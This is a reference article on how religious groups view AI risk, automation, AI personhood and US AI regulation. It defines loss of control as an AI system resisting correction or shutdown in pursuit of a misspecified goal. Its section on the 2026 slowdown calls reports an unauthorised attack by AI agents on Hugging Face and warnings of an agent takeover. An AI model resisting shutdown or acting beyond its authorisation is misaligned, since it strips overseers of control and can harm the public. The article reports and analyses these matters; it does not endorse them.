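# Religious groups' positions on AI risk and the automation of work

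## Who speaks for religious groups, and the policies they address

Religious groups have published positions on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019, when the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, led work on an evangelical statement of principles about it. Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and other leaders have since published their own. Most of these positions address one or more of three questions: whether advanced AI is dangerous, what happens to people when machines take over paid work, and how far governments should regulate the companies that build AI. Regulation has become an awkward question in the United States because President Donald Trump's administration wants few legal limits on AI but depends on the votes of religious conservatives, some of whose leaders have asked for more.

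### Four terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may have different systems in mind. A system that beats people at only one task, as chess programs have for decades, is not AGI. When Southern Baptists adopted the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* in 2023, they expected AI to "surpass human ability in particular ways", a much weaker forecast than AGI.

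Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those tasks would presumably include AI research, which is why some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This can happen without malice on the system's part. If developers train a system towards a slightly misspecified goal and it can plan ahead well enough, it may resist correction or shutdown because either would keep it from reaching that goal. In *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter to Trump hosted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, Christian leaders opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The phrase combines the ideas of superintelligence and loss of control without using either term.

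Labour automation is the use of machines, here AI, to do work that people were paid to do. It often replaces individual tasks before whole jobs. If software takes over document review at a law firm, a paralegal there may keep her job, or the firm may never hire the next paralegal.

### What counts as a church's position

Catholics have the most formal answer to who speaks for their church. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, and Catholic World Report's *EWTN News explains* (2026) places it within the pope's "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching authority. Encyclicals are not automatically infallible, but the Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) asks Catholics for a "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's teaching even when he is not formally defining a doctrine.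 It says they can tell how firmly a pope means something from the type of document, how often he repeats the point and his manner of speaking. By that standard, a claim about human dignity that a pope makes repeatedly carries more weight than a passing remark about chatbots.

Bishops have their own teaching authority when they teach in communion with the pope. Their letters on AI take different forms, including the pastoral letter, which bishops address to their own people. The bishops of Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., wrote one called "The Face of Christ in a Digital Age". An archbishop, a cardinal, a diocesan bishop and four auxiliary bishops signed it, according to Catholic News Agency's *Bishops warn artificial intelligence ‘can never replicate the soul’*.

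A letter to Congress is closer to lobbying. According to The Tablet, six committee chairmen of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) signed one on 9 June 2025. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* describes the letter as combining ethical principles and policy recommendations. According to the Second Vatican Council, the assent that Catholics owe their bishops concerns matters of faith and morals. A Catholic senator could therefore accept everything the chairmen wrote about human dignity and still vote against the policies they recommended.

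Each Southern Baptist church governs itself, with no pope or bishop above it. The nearest equivalent to an official Southern Baptist position is a resolution. *The FAQS*, a guide on the Gospel Coalition's evangelical website, describes how resolutions are adopted. Any member in good standing of a Southern Baptist church may propose up to three a year. A ten-member committee reads the proposals, can add its own, and recommends some of them to the annual meeting, where the churches' delegates, known as messengers, vote. The messengers can also adopt a proposal that the committee did not recommend, but only by a two-thirds majority.

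A resolution expresses an opinion and binds neither the convention's agencies nor its congregations. J. Robert White, quoted by The Gospel Coalition, treats it as the view only of messengers "gathered in a particular place at a particular time". Resolutions can still be cited long after they are adopted. In 1998 messengers adopted one on the moral character of public officials, and critics later quoted it against Southern Baptists who they thought had stopped caring about politicians' character.

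The Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI at its New Orleans meeting in June 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes it as probably the first statement on the ethics of AI from a major denominational body. The messengers called on government and industry leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. Baptist Standard's *SBC annual meeting draws 12,737 messengers* reports that the messengers came from 4,423 churches, or 9.4% of the convention's churches.

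A former head of the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm reported in The Christian Post (2023) that the convention's AI resolution passed overwhelmingly. He acknowledged that resolutions are not binding but called them a serious indicator of Southern Baptist consensus. He is probably right about this one, since the main dispute at the meeting was over women pastors, not AI. But more than nine in ten churches sent no one, and people who travel to New Orleans to vote on women pastors may not be typical of those who stayed home.

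An umbrella body is further removed from individual worshippers, because its members are mostly organisations. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which brings together evangelical denominations, churches and ministries, joined other faith leaders in 2025 in asking Congress not to stop the states from regulating AI. Its statement is in the association's name, with no mention of a vote by member churches, so it is good evidence of what the association wants but only weak evidence of what evangelicals in general think.

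With an open letter, the signatories answer only for themselves, whatever titles they put after their names. Two pastors, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, led the letter to Trump in May 2025. How many people joined them depends on who was counting, and when:

- Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* described the letter as signed by Moore and Rodriguez.
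- The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counted about a dozen prominent evangelicals.
- Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders.
- The Future of Life Institute left the letter open for signatures, and by January 2026 it had 32. They included a Latter-day Saint, a retired Church of England vicar and someone who signed simply as "Christian and father".

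One of the 32, Doug Clay, signed as general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, but his signature did not represent a vote by its churches. A news report that attributes a view to "evangelicals" may be based on a meeting of more than 12,000 church delegates or on a dozen signatures. The dozen signers may still have more influence, because a president can take a call from a pastor he knows, while nobody has to brief him on a resolution.

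### Evangelicals, mainline Protestants and religious conservatives

The US census does not ask about religion, so the standard figures come from surveys. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) is based on a survey of 36,908 adults conducted between July 2023 and March 2024.

| Group | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| Evangelical Protestants | 23% |
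| Catholics | 19% |
| Mainline Protestants | 11% |
| Members of historically Black Protestant churches | 5% |
| Latter-day Saints | 2% |
| Jews | 1.7% |
| Muslims | 1.2% |
| Buddhists | 1.1% |
| No religion | 29% |

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the faith. According to the Pew Research Center, evangelical churches tend to teach that accepting Jesus personally is the only way to salvation, and many began by splitting from established religious institutions. Mainline churches, such as the United Methodist Church and the Episcopal Church, tend to take a less exclusive view of salvation and put more weight on social reform. Pew counts historically Black churches as a separate group because slavery and segregation shaped them.

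Pew sorts people by denomination wherever it can. It counts every Southern Baptist as evangelical and every United Methodist as mainline, even a Methodist who calls herself born-again. For Protestants who name no particular denomination, Pew instead uses their race, whether they consider themselves born-again or evangelical, or both.

"Religious conservative" is a political label for people and organisations in any of these groups whose conservative politics rest on religious belief. Many are not evangelical. The Public Religion Research Institute's *Religion and the 2024 Presidential Election* reported that six in ten white Catholics, and the same share of white non-evangelical Protestants, voted for Trump. Not all of those voters had religious reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how many religious conservatives there are. Not every evangelical is conservative, either. Most are white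 and Republican, as Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025) reported from the same Pew survey, but the group is racially and politically mixed.

Political reporting usually deals with a smaller group, white evangelicals. White evangelical Protestants are 13% of adults in PRRI's count, which Contreras (2026), in *White evangelicals lose electoral ground while religious nones expand their influence*, compares with white evangelicals' 17% share of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. Some of the gap may reflect unusually high turnout, but the two surveys also define the group differently. Exit polls have used the category "white evangelical or born-again Christian", which, as Pew Research Center pointed out in 2018, also includes Catholics and members of other faiths.

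### Why evangelicals matter to a Republican administration

White evangelicals vote Republican more heavily than almost any other large religious group, and have done so since well before Trump. Mesa (2026), in *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami*, reported that they chose Republican House candidates over Democrats by 82% to 16% in the Fox News Voter Poll for the 2026 midterms. All other voters preferred Democrats by 63% to 35%. White evangelicals made up 17% of the electorate, so these figures imply that they cast about a third of all Republican House votes. They also made up nearly a third of Trump's winning coalition in 2024. Although Catholic bishops have formal authority, Catholics split almost evenly in 2026, with 50% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

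White evangelical Protestants are shrinking as a share of the electorate. They made up 21% or 23% of voters in 2024, depending on the survey, though some of the drop may only reflect the difference between midterm and presidential years. Pew found that their approval of Trump also fell, from 78% in January 2025 to 58% in the autumn of 2026.

It is harder to judge how much power this gives evangelical leaders over a question like AI. A party cannot easily win without a third of its voters, but leaders can use that as leverage only if those voters are willing to leave or at least stay at home. The sociologist Andrew Whitehead told Mesa that there is "no empirical evidence" of white evangelicals ever moving away from the party. The political scientist Ryan Burge listed "less government regulation" among the things they favour, so a leader who asks for AI rules cannot assume that followers agree.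 Evangelical leaders probably gain more from access to government than from threatening to withdraw support. Trump set up a White House Faith Office in 2025, and Contreras judges that the religious right's shrinking numbers have not yet weakened its influence in Washington.

### How American AI law is made

Congress can pass a national law on AI, which normally needs the president's signature. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order without waiting for Congress, and each of the fifty states can pass its own laws. By June 2026 the states were doing most of the regulating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress had stalled, while state legislators of both parties wrote rules on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe such as a biological attack.

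Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can replace the states' AI rules with a national standard. It can also forbid states to enforce their rules and put nothing in their place. People in this debate call such a ban a "moratorium", which can be confusing because campaigners who want to pause AI development use the same word. In the religious letters about state law, it means a halt to state regulation, not to AI development.

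An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the one Trump signed in December 2025 used indirect means. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and he threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband, from states with such laws. He exempted laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children. Six months later, ABC News reported that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. The White House was also urging Congress to preempt state laws by statute.

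Supporters of fast development argue for preemption by pointing out that a company usually offers the same AI model in every state. If the states' rules differ, the company must either build separate versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which in effect lets one large state regulate the whole country. Trump also argued that the industry is spending trillions of dollars in a race with China, and that a clutter of state rules could cause the US to lose. Critics in both parties answered that with so little federal regulation in place, a ban on state rules would be a gift to the largest AI companies.

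Much of this dispute depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. A strict national standard would also preempt them, and could leave AI companies more tightly regulated than before. The administration's own framework asked Congress to combine preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January 2027 a preemption law will need Democratic votes to pass Congress and go to Trump for his signature.

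## The image of God, idolatry and providence in arguments about AI

Christian leaders who write about AI draw mostly on the beliefs that God made human beings in his image, put them in charge of the earth, forbids them to worship anything but him, and governs history. The fullest evangelical use of these beliefs is *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released in Washington on 11 April 2019. Each of its twelve articles pairs an affirmation with a denial. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches, reprints the text.

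### Worth that does not depend on ability

The doctrine of the image of God comes from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes men and women in his image and gives them rule over the other creatures. Theologians have never agreed on what the image consists of. Augustine and Aquinas located it mainly in the mind, and on their view a machine that reasoned better than people would at least need some explaining. Southern Baptists have argued from a different view, on which the image is a standing that God confers:

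1. God made every human being in his image.
2. Human worth comes from that act of God, and not from anything people can do.
3. God has given the same standing to nothing else in creation.
4. So no machine has human worth, however able it becomes.

Article 1 of the 2019 statement affirms that every person has "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency" and denies that anyone should assign these to technology. Article 12 extends the denial to all future AI. The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution criticizes society for defining being human "merely in human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". Ontological status means what a thing is, as distinct from what it can do. *"No machine bears the image of God"* (Yaffee 2026) reported that the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions was reminding believers that AI is only a tool.

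The argument that people have worth because they are made in God's image does not depend on their abilities, so machines that outperform people do not refute it. Christians who argue this way usually have human cases in mind. If worth depended on intelligence, a woman with advanced dementia would have less worth than her doctor, and both might soon have less than the hospital's software.

But if worth does not depend on ability, the signers cannot support step 3 by pointing to things that machines still do badly. They have to rely on scripture, and the verses they cite under Article 1 are about people. Genesis teaches that God made humans in his image, but the claim that he will never give anything similar to a machine is a further inference. Most evangelicals will find it obvious, but someone outside the faith has no reason to accept it.

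Russell Moore, the ERLC's president in 2019, has since defended human uniqueness more loosely. In *A Different Image of God for an Era of AI*, Moore (2025) argued that being human is not about "stuff" that anyone could weigh or quantify, and that life has a mystery nobody can upload. This argument is probably more useful in preaching than in law, since a court has to know which things count as persons.

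The signers treat moral responsibility and human worth together, but responsibility is the harder case. In Article 3 they say that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility". But moral agency looks like an ability, or a set of abilities: understanding reasons, choosing between them, and knowing that an act is wrong. A newborn baby has full human worth but no moral responsibility, so Christians already separate the two. Evidence can bear on what machines are capable of in a way that it can't bear on God-given worth, and the signers offer no evidence for their claim about machines.

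They do have other, stronger grounds. They write that God will judge people for what they and their tools do. On this view, responsibility depends on who must answer for a harm, whatever the machine can do. A general could not escape blame, before God or a court martial, by saying that the targeting system decided. The principle is harder to apply when an AI system does something its developers neither intended nor foresaw, because we normally blame people for what they could have expected. The developers would still have to answer for deciding to build and release the system.

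### Stewardship as permission and limit

In Genesis, God also tells the first people to fill the earth and rule it, and places the man in a garden to tend it. Christians call this task stewardship, because a steward looks after someone else's property, and the task includes making tools. The 2019 statement therefore treats AI as a product of God-given creativity, and Article 2 describes its proper use as obedience to God's command. The statement also calls medical advances made with AI an expression of God's grace. Someone who accepts this view cannot condemn AI simply for being new or unnatural.

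A steward also can't simply do whatever is most profitable. The ERLC's research team wrote in the 2025 guide that Christians may pursue efficiency, convenience and profit, but only within a framework of human dignity, and that the main question about a tool is whether we should use it, not whether we can. They also reject the idea that technology is neutral until someone uses it well or badly, and say that users "are discipled by" their tools. A pastor who has software draft his sermons may preach sound ones but lose the habit of studying the Bible, which was supposed to change him before he taught others.

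Article 1 of "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" (2019) contains the statement's most important limit on advanced AI. The signers deny that any technology should "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. The article does not mention loss of control, but the ban would plainly cover it, along with a deliberate handover. If a superintelligence ran the economy well, harmed nobody and had the consent of every government, someone worried only about safety might have no complaint. Someone who held to Article 1 would still object, on the grounds that God had given the job to people.

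The point at which delegation becomes usurpation is much less clear. An autopilot flies the aircraft for most of a journey, and few Christians think the pilots have abandoned their stewardship. The signers offer no test, such as whether a person can still overrule the system or understands enough to know when to do so. The article therefore rules out the extreme case but gives little guidance on cases such as a bank that lets software decide who gets a mortgage.

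### Idolatry and the Tower of Babel

Under Article 2, the signers cite the first of the Ten Commandments, which forbids Israel to have any other gods. Idols in the Bible are often things people have made, and the prophet Isaiah mocks a man who cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over half of the wood and prays to the other half. The signers argue similarly that only God can save people from sin and death, so anyone who looks to a machine to do this is treating a human product as a god. They write that AI "is not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love". They add in Article 4 that death and disease will not finally end apart from Christ, and in Article 12 that AI will not satisfy the longing for a perfect world.

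Some people do talk about AI in the way the signers condemn. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, described parts of Silicon Valley where people associate AI with salvation, extinction and a future beyond the human. The charge of idolatry fits an investor who expects AI to abolish death, but not a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. It also doesn't fit a researcher who thinks superintelligence is possible and frightening, because people can believe something is powerful without worshipping it. A preacher who calls all talk of superintelligence idolatrous is criticizing what the speakers worship, without addressing whether their forecast is right.

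The accusation is sometimes directed at the machine instead of the people. Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, reported that Joseph Hutchinson, pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" in a sermon mainly about the end times. Taken literally, his claim conflicts with Article 3 of the 2019 statement. A machine that wanted to take God's place would be guilty of a sin, and the statement's signers deny that a machine can be guilty of anything.

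The story of Babel, in Genesis 11, adds ambition to the charge. People who share one language learn to bake bricks and start building a city with a tower to the heavens, hoping to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language and scatters them. The story doesn't present brickmaking itself as wrong, so Christians who apply it to AI criticize the builders' motives, especially the wish for greatness and security without God. Pope Leo XIV uses the story in *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Southern Baptist messengers did not use it in 2023, when they cited nothing in Genesis after chapter 5.

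People can use the Babel analogy to argue for different AI policies. Someone who distrusts AI companies can compare the tower to a giant data centre. But the builders were also a united humanity working on a single project, and some Christians read the story as a warning against world government. On that reading, an international authority to control AI might resemble Babel at least as much as a private laboratory does.

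### Providence and the fear of catastrophe

Providence is the belief that God governs history, including human failures. The 2019 statement draws on this belief to say that "Christians must not fear the future or any technological development". Article 12 adds that nothing humans create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as his image-bearers. In 2023, Southern Baptist messengers likewise wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope" (hope based on how God will bring history to its end) "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection".

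The doctrine of providence, in its ordinary form, does not imply that an AI catastrophe is less likely than it would be in a world without God. Christians believe that God was sovereign during the Black Death and both world wars. If his rule was compatible with those, it is compatible with an AI disaster on the same scale. A believer who put the chance of one at 10% before thinking about providence therefore has no reason to lower it afterwards.

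Some believers hold a stronger version of the doctrine that does bear on extinction. They believe God has promised to end history himself, with human beings there to see it, so AI cannot kill everyone first. Article 12 leans this way. However, the convention's confession of faith, which the messengers quoted in 2023, says God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way", which leaves the means open. Even a firm promise that humanity will survive would rule out only extinction, not the deaths of most people. An engineered pandemic that killed nine people in ten, for example, would leave about 800 million alive.

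Providence is better used as a reason not to despair. A believer who thinks the odds are bad can keep working, because the final outcome does not depend on that work alone. The Gospels also warn against relying on God's protection. When the devil invites Jesus to jump from the top of the temple and let the angels catch him, Jesus refuses because people should not put God to the test. A company would be putting God to the test if it released a system it could not control and trusted him not to let things go too far.

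The 2019 statement was meant to get the church to act before AI changed its communities, not to leave the matter to providence. Moore said in the ERLC's news release, which Christianity Today quoted in its report on the launch, that no issues "keep me awake at night" like technology and AI. *What are the odds you should worry about AI?* (Monte, 2026), an opinion piece for Baptist News Global, takes seriously an AI researcher's estimate that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade is above one in ten. Moore's and Monte's concern need not mean that they lack faith. But the sentence about not fearing the future is easy to misuse, because a congregation that hears "do not be afraid" may think there is nothing to do.

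### What the Southern Baptist documents ask of government

In Article 11 of the 2019 statement, on public policy, the signers hold that governments exist to protect people from harm, punish wrongdoing and uphold civil liberties, and that the public should help shape AI policy instead of leaving it to developers and officials. They also hold that governments and companies may not use AI to violate human rights, and that no one should give an AI the authority to govern.

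That last denial would rule out an AI judge with the final word or an AI legislature. Otherwise the signers ask for very little that an official could act on, and they name no agency and propose no law. They seem at least as interested in limiting governments' use of AI as in having governments regulate it. In Article 5 they oppose AI that would "subjugate human autonomy under the power of the state", and in Article 8 they defend privacy and personal property against both states and corporations.

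The messengers of 2023 went slightly further by asking leaders to "regulate" AI, among other things, and asking that human dignity be central to any regulations. The resolution gives little support to the view that government should leave AI alone, but it does not settle how much regulation there should be or who should do it. A senator who voted to block state AI laws could accurately quote its phrase "the utmost care and discernment" to argue for one well-considered national standard, and a senator who voted the other way could quote it to argue for letting the states act while Congress is stalled. To settle that disagreement, the resolution would have to name the companies it covers, specify what they must do, and set some penalty for refusing.

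These statements are vague partly because messengers from thousands of self-governing churches can agree that people bear God's image much more easily than they can agree on a licensing scheme. The doctrines themselves are also general. The image of God rules out doing certain things to a person, and stewardship forbids giving up human rule, but a legislator can't use either doctrine to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable in exchange for better medicine.

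### Evangelical criticism of the 2019 statement

People who shared the statement's premises received it warmly. Mind Matters, a site belonging to a centre that promotes belief in human exceptionalism, published *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019). Evangelicals who worked with technology had more mixed views. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of AI and Faith, called the statement a pioneering move but told Christianity Today that it was "less strong on the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology".

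Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text before publication, thought the drafters were somewhat "anemic" about how sin affects the development of AI, and wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do. The point about sin matters for policy, because Christians who believe that sin distorts everyone's judgement have a reason not to let a company judge its own product. Its managers will be proud of the product, want the money and fear losing to a rival. The signers acknowledge the Fall, the doctrine that human disobedience has damaged all of creation, but they make little use of it. The messengers of 2023 applied the doctrine more fully. They wrote that the Fall had harmed the development of AI as well as its use, and complained that companies often deploy technology merely for profit, efficiency and productivity, at the expense of human dignity.

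Writing in the Wall Street Journal, S. Joshua Swamidass, who teaches at the medical and engineering schools of Washington University in St. Louis, gave the harshest verdict on the statement. In *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*, he welcomed religious leaders' interest and argued that scientists should not be the only people with a say in AI's future. But "as an artificial-intelligence scientist and evangelical Christian", he found the document disappointing. He said its common theme was what it means to be human, and he described the AI of the day as mindless and usually without a body.

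Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wanted more theological and technological diversity. Jason Thacker, who led the project, replied to such complaints in the ERLC's *Nine months later*. He said the narrowness was deliberate because the drafters had never claimed to speak for all evangelicals, let alone all Christians. He added that they had kept the text short and wanted it to last. He also conceded that a few of its subjects, such as sexual uses of AI and "the possibility of advanced AGI systems", were not yet pressing.

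Six years later the ERLC's guide for churches included the case of a lonely teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot and was discussing sexuality and self-harm with it. The case makes Thacker's decision to prepare categories early look sensible, but the guide's advice to the parents also shows the limits of those categories. The statement supplies the principle that a machine is no substitute for a person, but a secular counsellor might also make the guide's practical suggestions, such as parental controls, shared access to devices and professional help.

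### The argument against legal personhood for AI

In December 2026 religious leaders drew on the doctrine of human uniqueness in an interfaith statement, "Against Personhood for AI", which opposes treating AI systems as persons in law or morals. The Faith Family Technology Network organised the statement. *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* (Christian, 2026) reports that the network began in 2025 with sponsorship from the Institute for Family Studies, a Virginia research organisation that works on marriage and family life.

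Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting 'AI personhood'* (2026) counted nearly 150 signers. Crossmap News' *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026), summarising a report by the Christian news organisation WORLD, counted more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders. The counts may differ because people were still signing. Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI* identified fifteen Catholic bishops among the signers. Protestants, Jews and Muslims also signed, as did employees of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

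The signers were responding to proposals in Delaware and Argentina to recognise companies run by AI agents. They call AI personhood a "category error" because they hold that personhood belongs to living beings, an idea that many of their traditions base on the immortal soul or on a "divinely-inspired breath of life". The breath of life comes from Genesis 2, where God breathes into the man he has formed from dust, and the Quran also describes God breathing his spirit into Adam. This gives Jews, Christians and Muslims more common ground than a Protestant account of the image of God would. The signers describe AI systems as "made, not born". InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) reports that they think these systems deserve the respect people owe to other artefacts, but not the moral status of a person.

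As a point about law, "category error" is too strong. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name, for example by owning property, making contracts and being a party to a lawsuit. Business corporations have been legal persons for centuries without being thought to have souls, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to a river. The Future of Life Institute's survey of arguments for AI personhood includes practical convenience of this kind. Even if the signers' theology shows that an AI cannot be a person in the sense that a child is, it does not show that lawmakers would be confused if they gave an AI-run company a bank account and the ability to be sued.

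They also predict harms, and these need separate treatment:

- **Liability.** The signers fear that AI companies would escape responsibility for their products. This is their best argument. A corporation today has human directors and officers whom a court can hold to account. If an AI ran the company, the developer could blame the company, and the company might own next to nothing. Lawmakers could respond by requiring insurance or by keeping the developer liable, but they would have to do so deliberately.
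- **Disability.** Gazeta do Povo's *Religiões assinam carta contra personalidade jurídica para inteligência artificial* (2026) summarises the worry that if intelligence alone made something a person, people with mental disabilities would count for less. This repeats the argument from the image of God in secular terms, and it is sound against anyone who would grant AI rights for being clever. It has no force against a law that recognises AI-run companies for convenience, since corporations did not become legal persons by passing an intelligence test.
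- **Relationships.** The signers also expect legal recognition to make romances with machines more respectable and so to weaken families. That is possible, but people are forming such attachments already without any help from the law.

A more difficult objection, included in the Future of Life Institute's survey, is that if AI systems can become sentient, people might mistreat them, and legal rights could protect them. The doctrine of the image of God does not answer this. Animals do not bear God's image either, yet Proverbs praises the righteous man for caring about the life of his beast. A Christian could deny that a machine has human worth and still owe it something if it could feel pain. To hold that we owe AI only what we owe other artefacts, the signers must also claim that it is not conscious. They do, but that is a claim about what machines are like, which Genesis does not address.

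People can also reach the signers' conclusion without their theology. Move to Amend (2026), a campaign against constitutional rights for corporations, rejected AI personhood in April, arguing that the US Constitution guarantees its rights only to human beings. This position is arguably more consistent than the religious leaders', since the campaigners also reject corporate personhood and don't have to explain an exception for corporations.

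*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, published in April 2026 by the Institute for Family Studies, the network's sponsor, presented legal rights for AI as likely in at least some places. Its evidence included free speech defences in lawsuits over chatbots and the European Parliament's past interest in "electronic persons". American state legislatures have mostly been moving against AI personhood. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something related. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

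The same analysis objects most strongly to the declarations about consciousness, because lawmakers cannot resolve that scientific and philosophical question. A state can keep developers liable for what their systems do without resolving it. It could refuse to recognise AI-run companies solely to preserve that liability, which would allow legislators who disagree about souls to support the same bill.

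## How religious leaders judge the danger of uncontrollable AI

Religious leaders disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and those who think it could happen disagree about what to do. Some want governments to ban superintelligence, others want AI companies to slow down, and others want useful AI tools as quickly as possible. A few see superintelligence as a myth that Silicon Valley has turned into a religion, and some preachers find AI in the Bible's prophecies about the end of the world. Hardly any religious leaders give a numerical estimate of the chance of disaster.

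### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most specific demand that well-known religious figures have signed is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They do not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to measure either condition.

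Hardin (2026) names three religious signatories in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They are Johnnie Moore, one of the two pastors who led the 2025 letter to Trump; Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI. SpaceDaily described Benanti as the Vatican's AI expert, but he and the other two signed only for themselves. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures that month. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

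The prohibition would not cover today's chatbots or, on paper, even AGI, since a system that only matches human ability is not a superintelligence. That could leave regulators very little time, because a company with AGI might develop a prohibited system within months, perhaps without being sure when it had done so.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense." The statement would put the burden of proof on developers. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and the signatories want similar proof for superintelligence, but before anyone builds it.

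The two evangelicals gave different reasons for signing. Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary", and repeated almost word for word his letter's sentence against smarter-than-human machines. Kim warned against a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters". Good enough rules might satisfy Kim, but Moore's objection is harder to satisfy, because proof that the machines were safe would not answer his charge that they are immoral.

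The day after the statement's release, Kim and Moore signed a joint Christian and Jewish statement at a summit in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Rabbi David Bashevkin, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition among the other signatories. The signatories asked for human control of AI. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, this demand has much the same effect as a prohibition, though it sounds milder.

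### Reactions to the slowdown calls of September 2026

For most of the following year, religious leaders worried about superintelligence were asking AI companies for restraint that the companies had not called for themselves. That changed in September 2026. *AI takeover*, a report in the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now, describes what happened. In July, a swarm of AI agents launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea.

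Amodei worried mainly about loss of control. He warned that within a year a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones in July, but more capable, could hypothetically take over the entire internet and cause a financial catastrophe. In Britain, 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence.

Christians who welcomed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown were not necessarily endorsing his goal. A company that slows down still expects to build superintelligence and wants time to make it safe. Someone who thinks God gave the government of the earth to people alone would want a prohibition, because they would object to a superintelligence built in 2040 as much as to one built in 2028.

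Russell Moore, who led the Southern Baptists' policy arm when it released the 2019 statement, was among those who took the executives seriously. In his Christianity Today column *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), he presented the heads of the leading companies as agreeing that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares. *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), from the conservative Christian broadcaster CBN News, reported the executives' warnings. Monte's Baptist opinion piece began with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned after three years of research at two of the leading AI companies, and asked readers to take time over his reason for leaving.

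In *Experts*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, Gina Christian (2026) interviewed two Catholic specialists who also backed the slowdown. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a chatbot trained on Catholic teaching, called the alerts "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so "their judgment should be very respected". By then, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development.

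The British Christians who spoke to Evangelicals Now were more divided:

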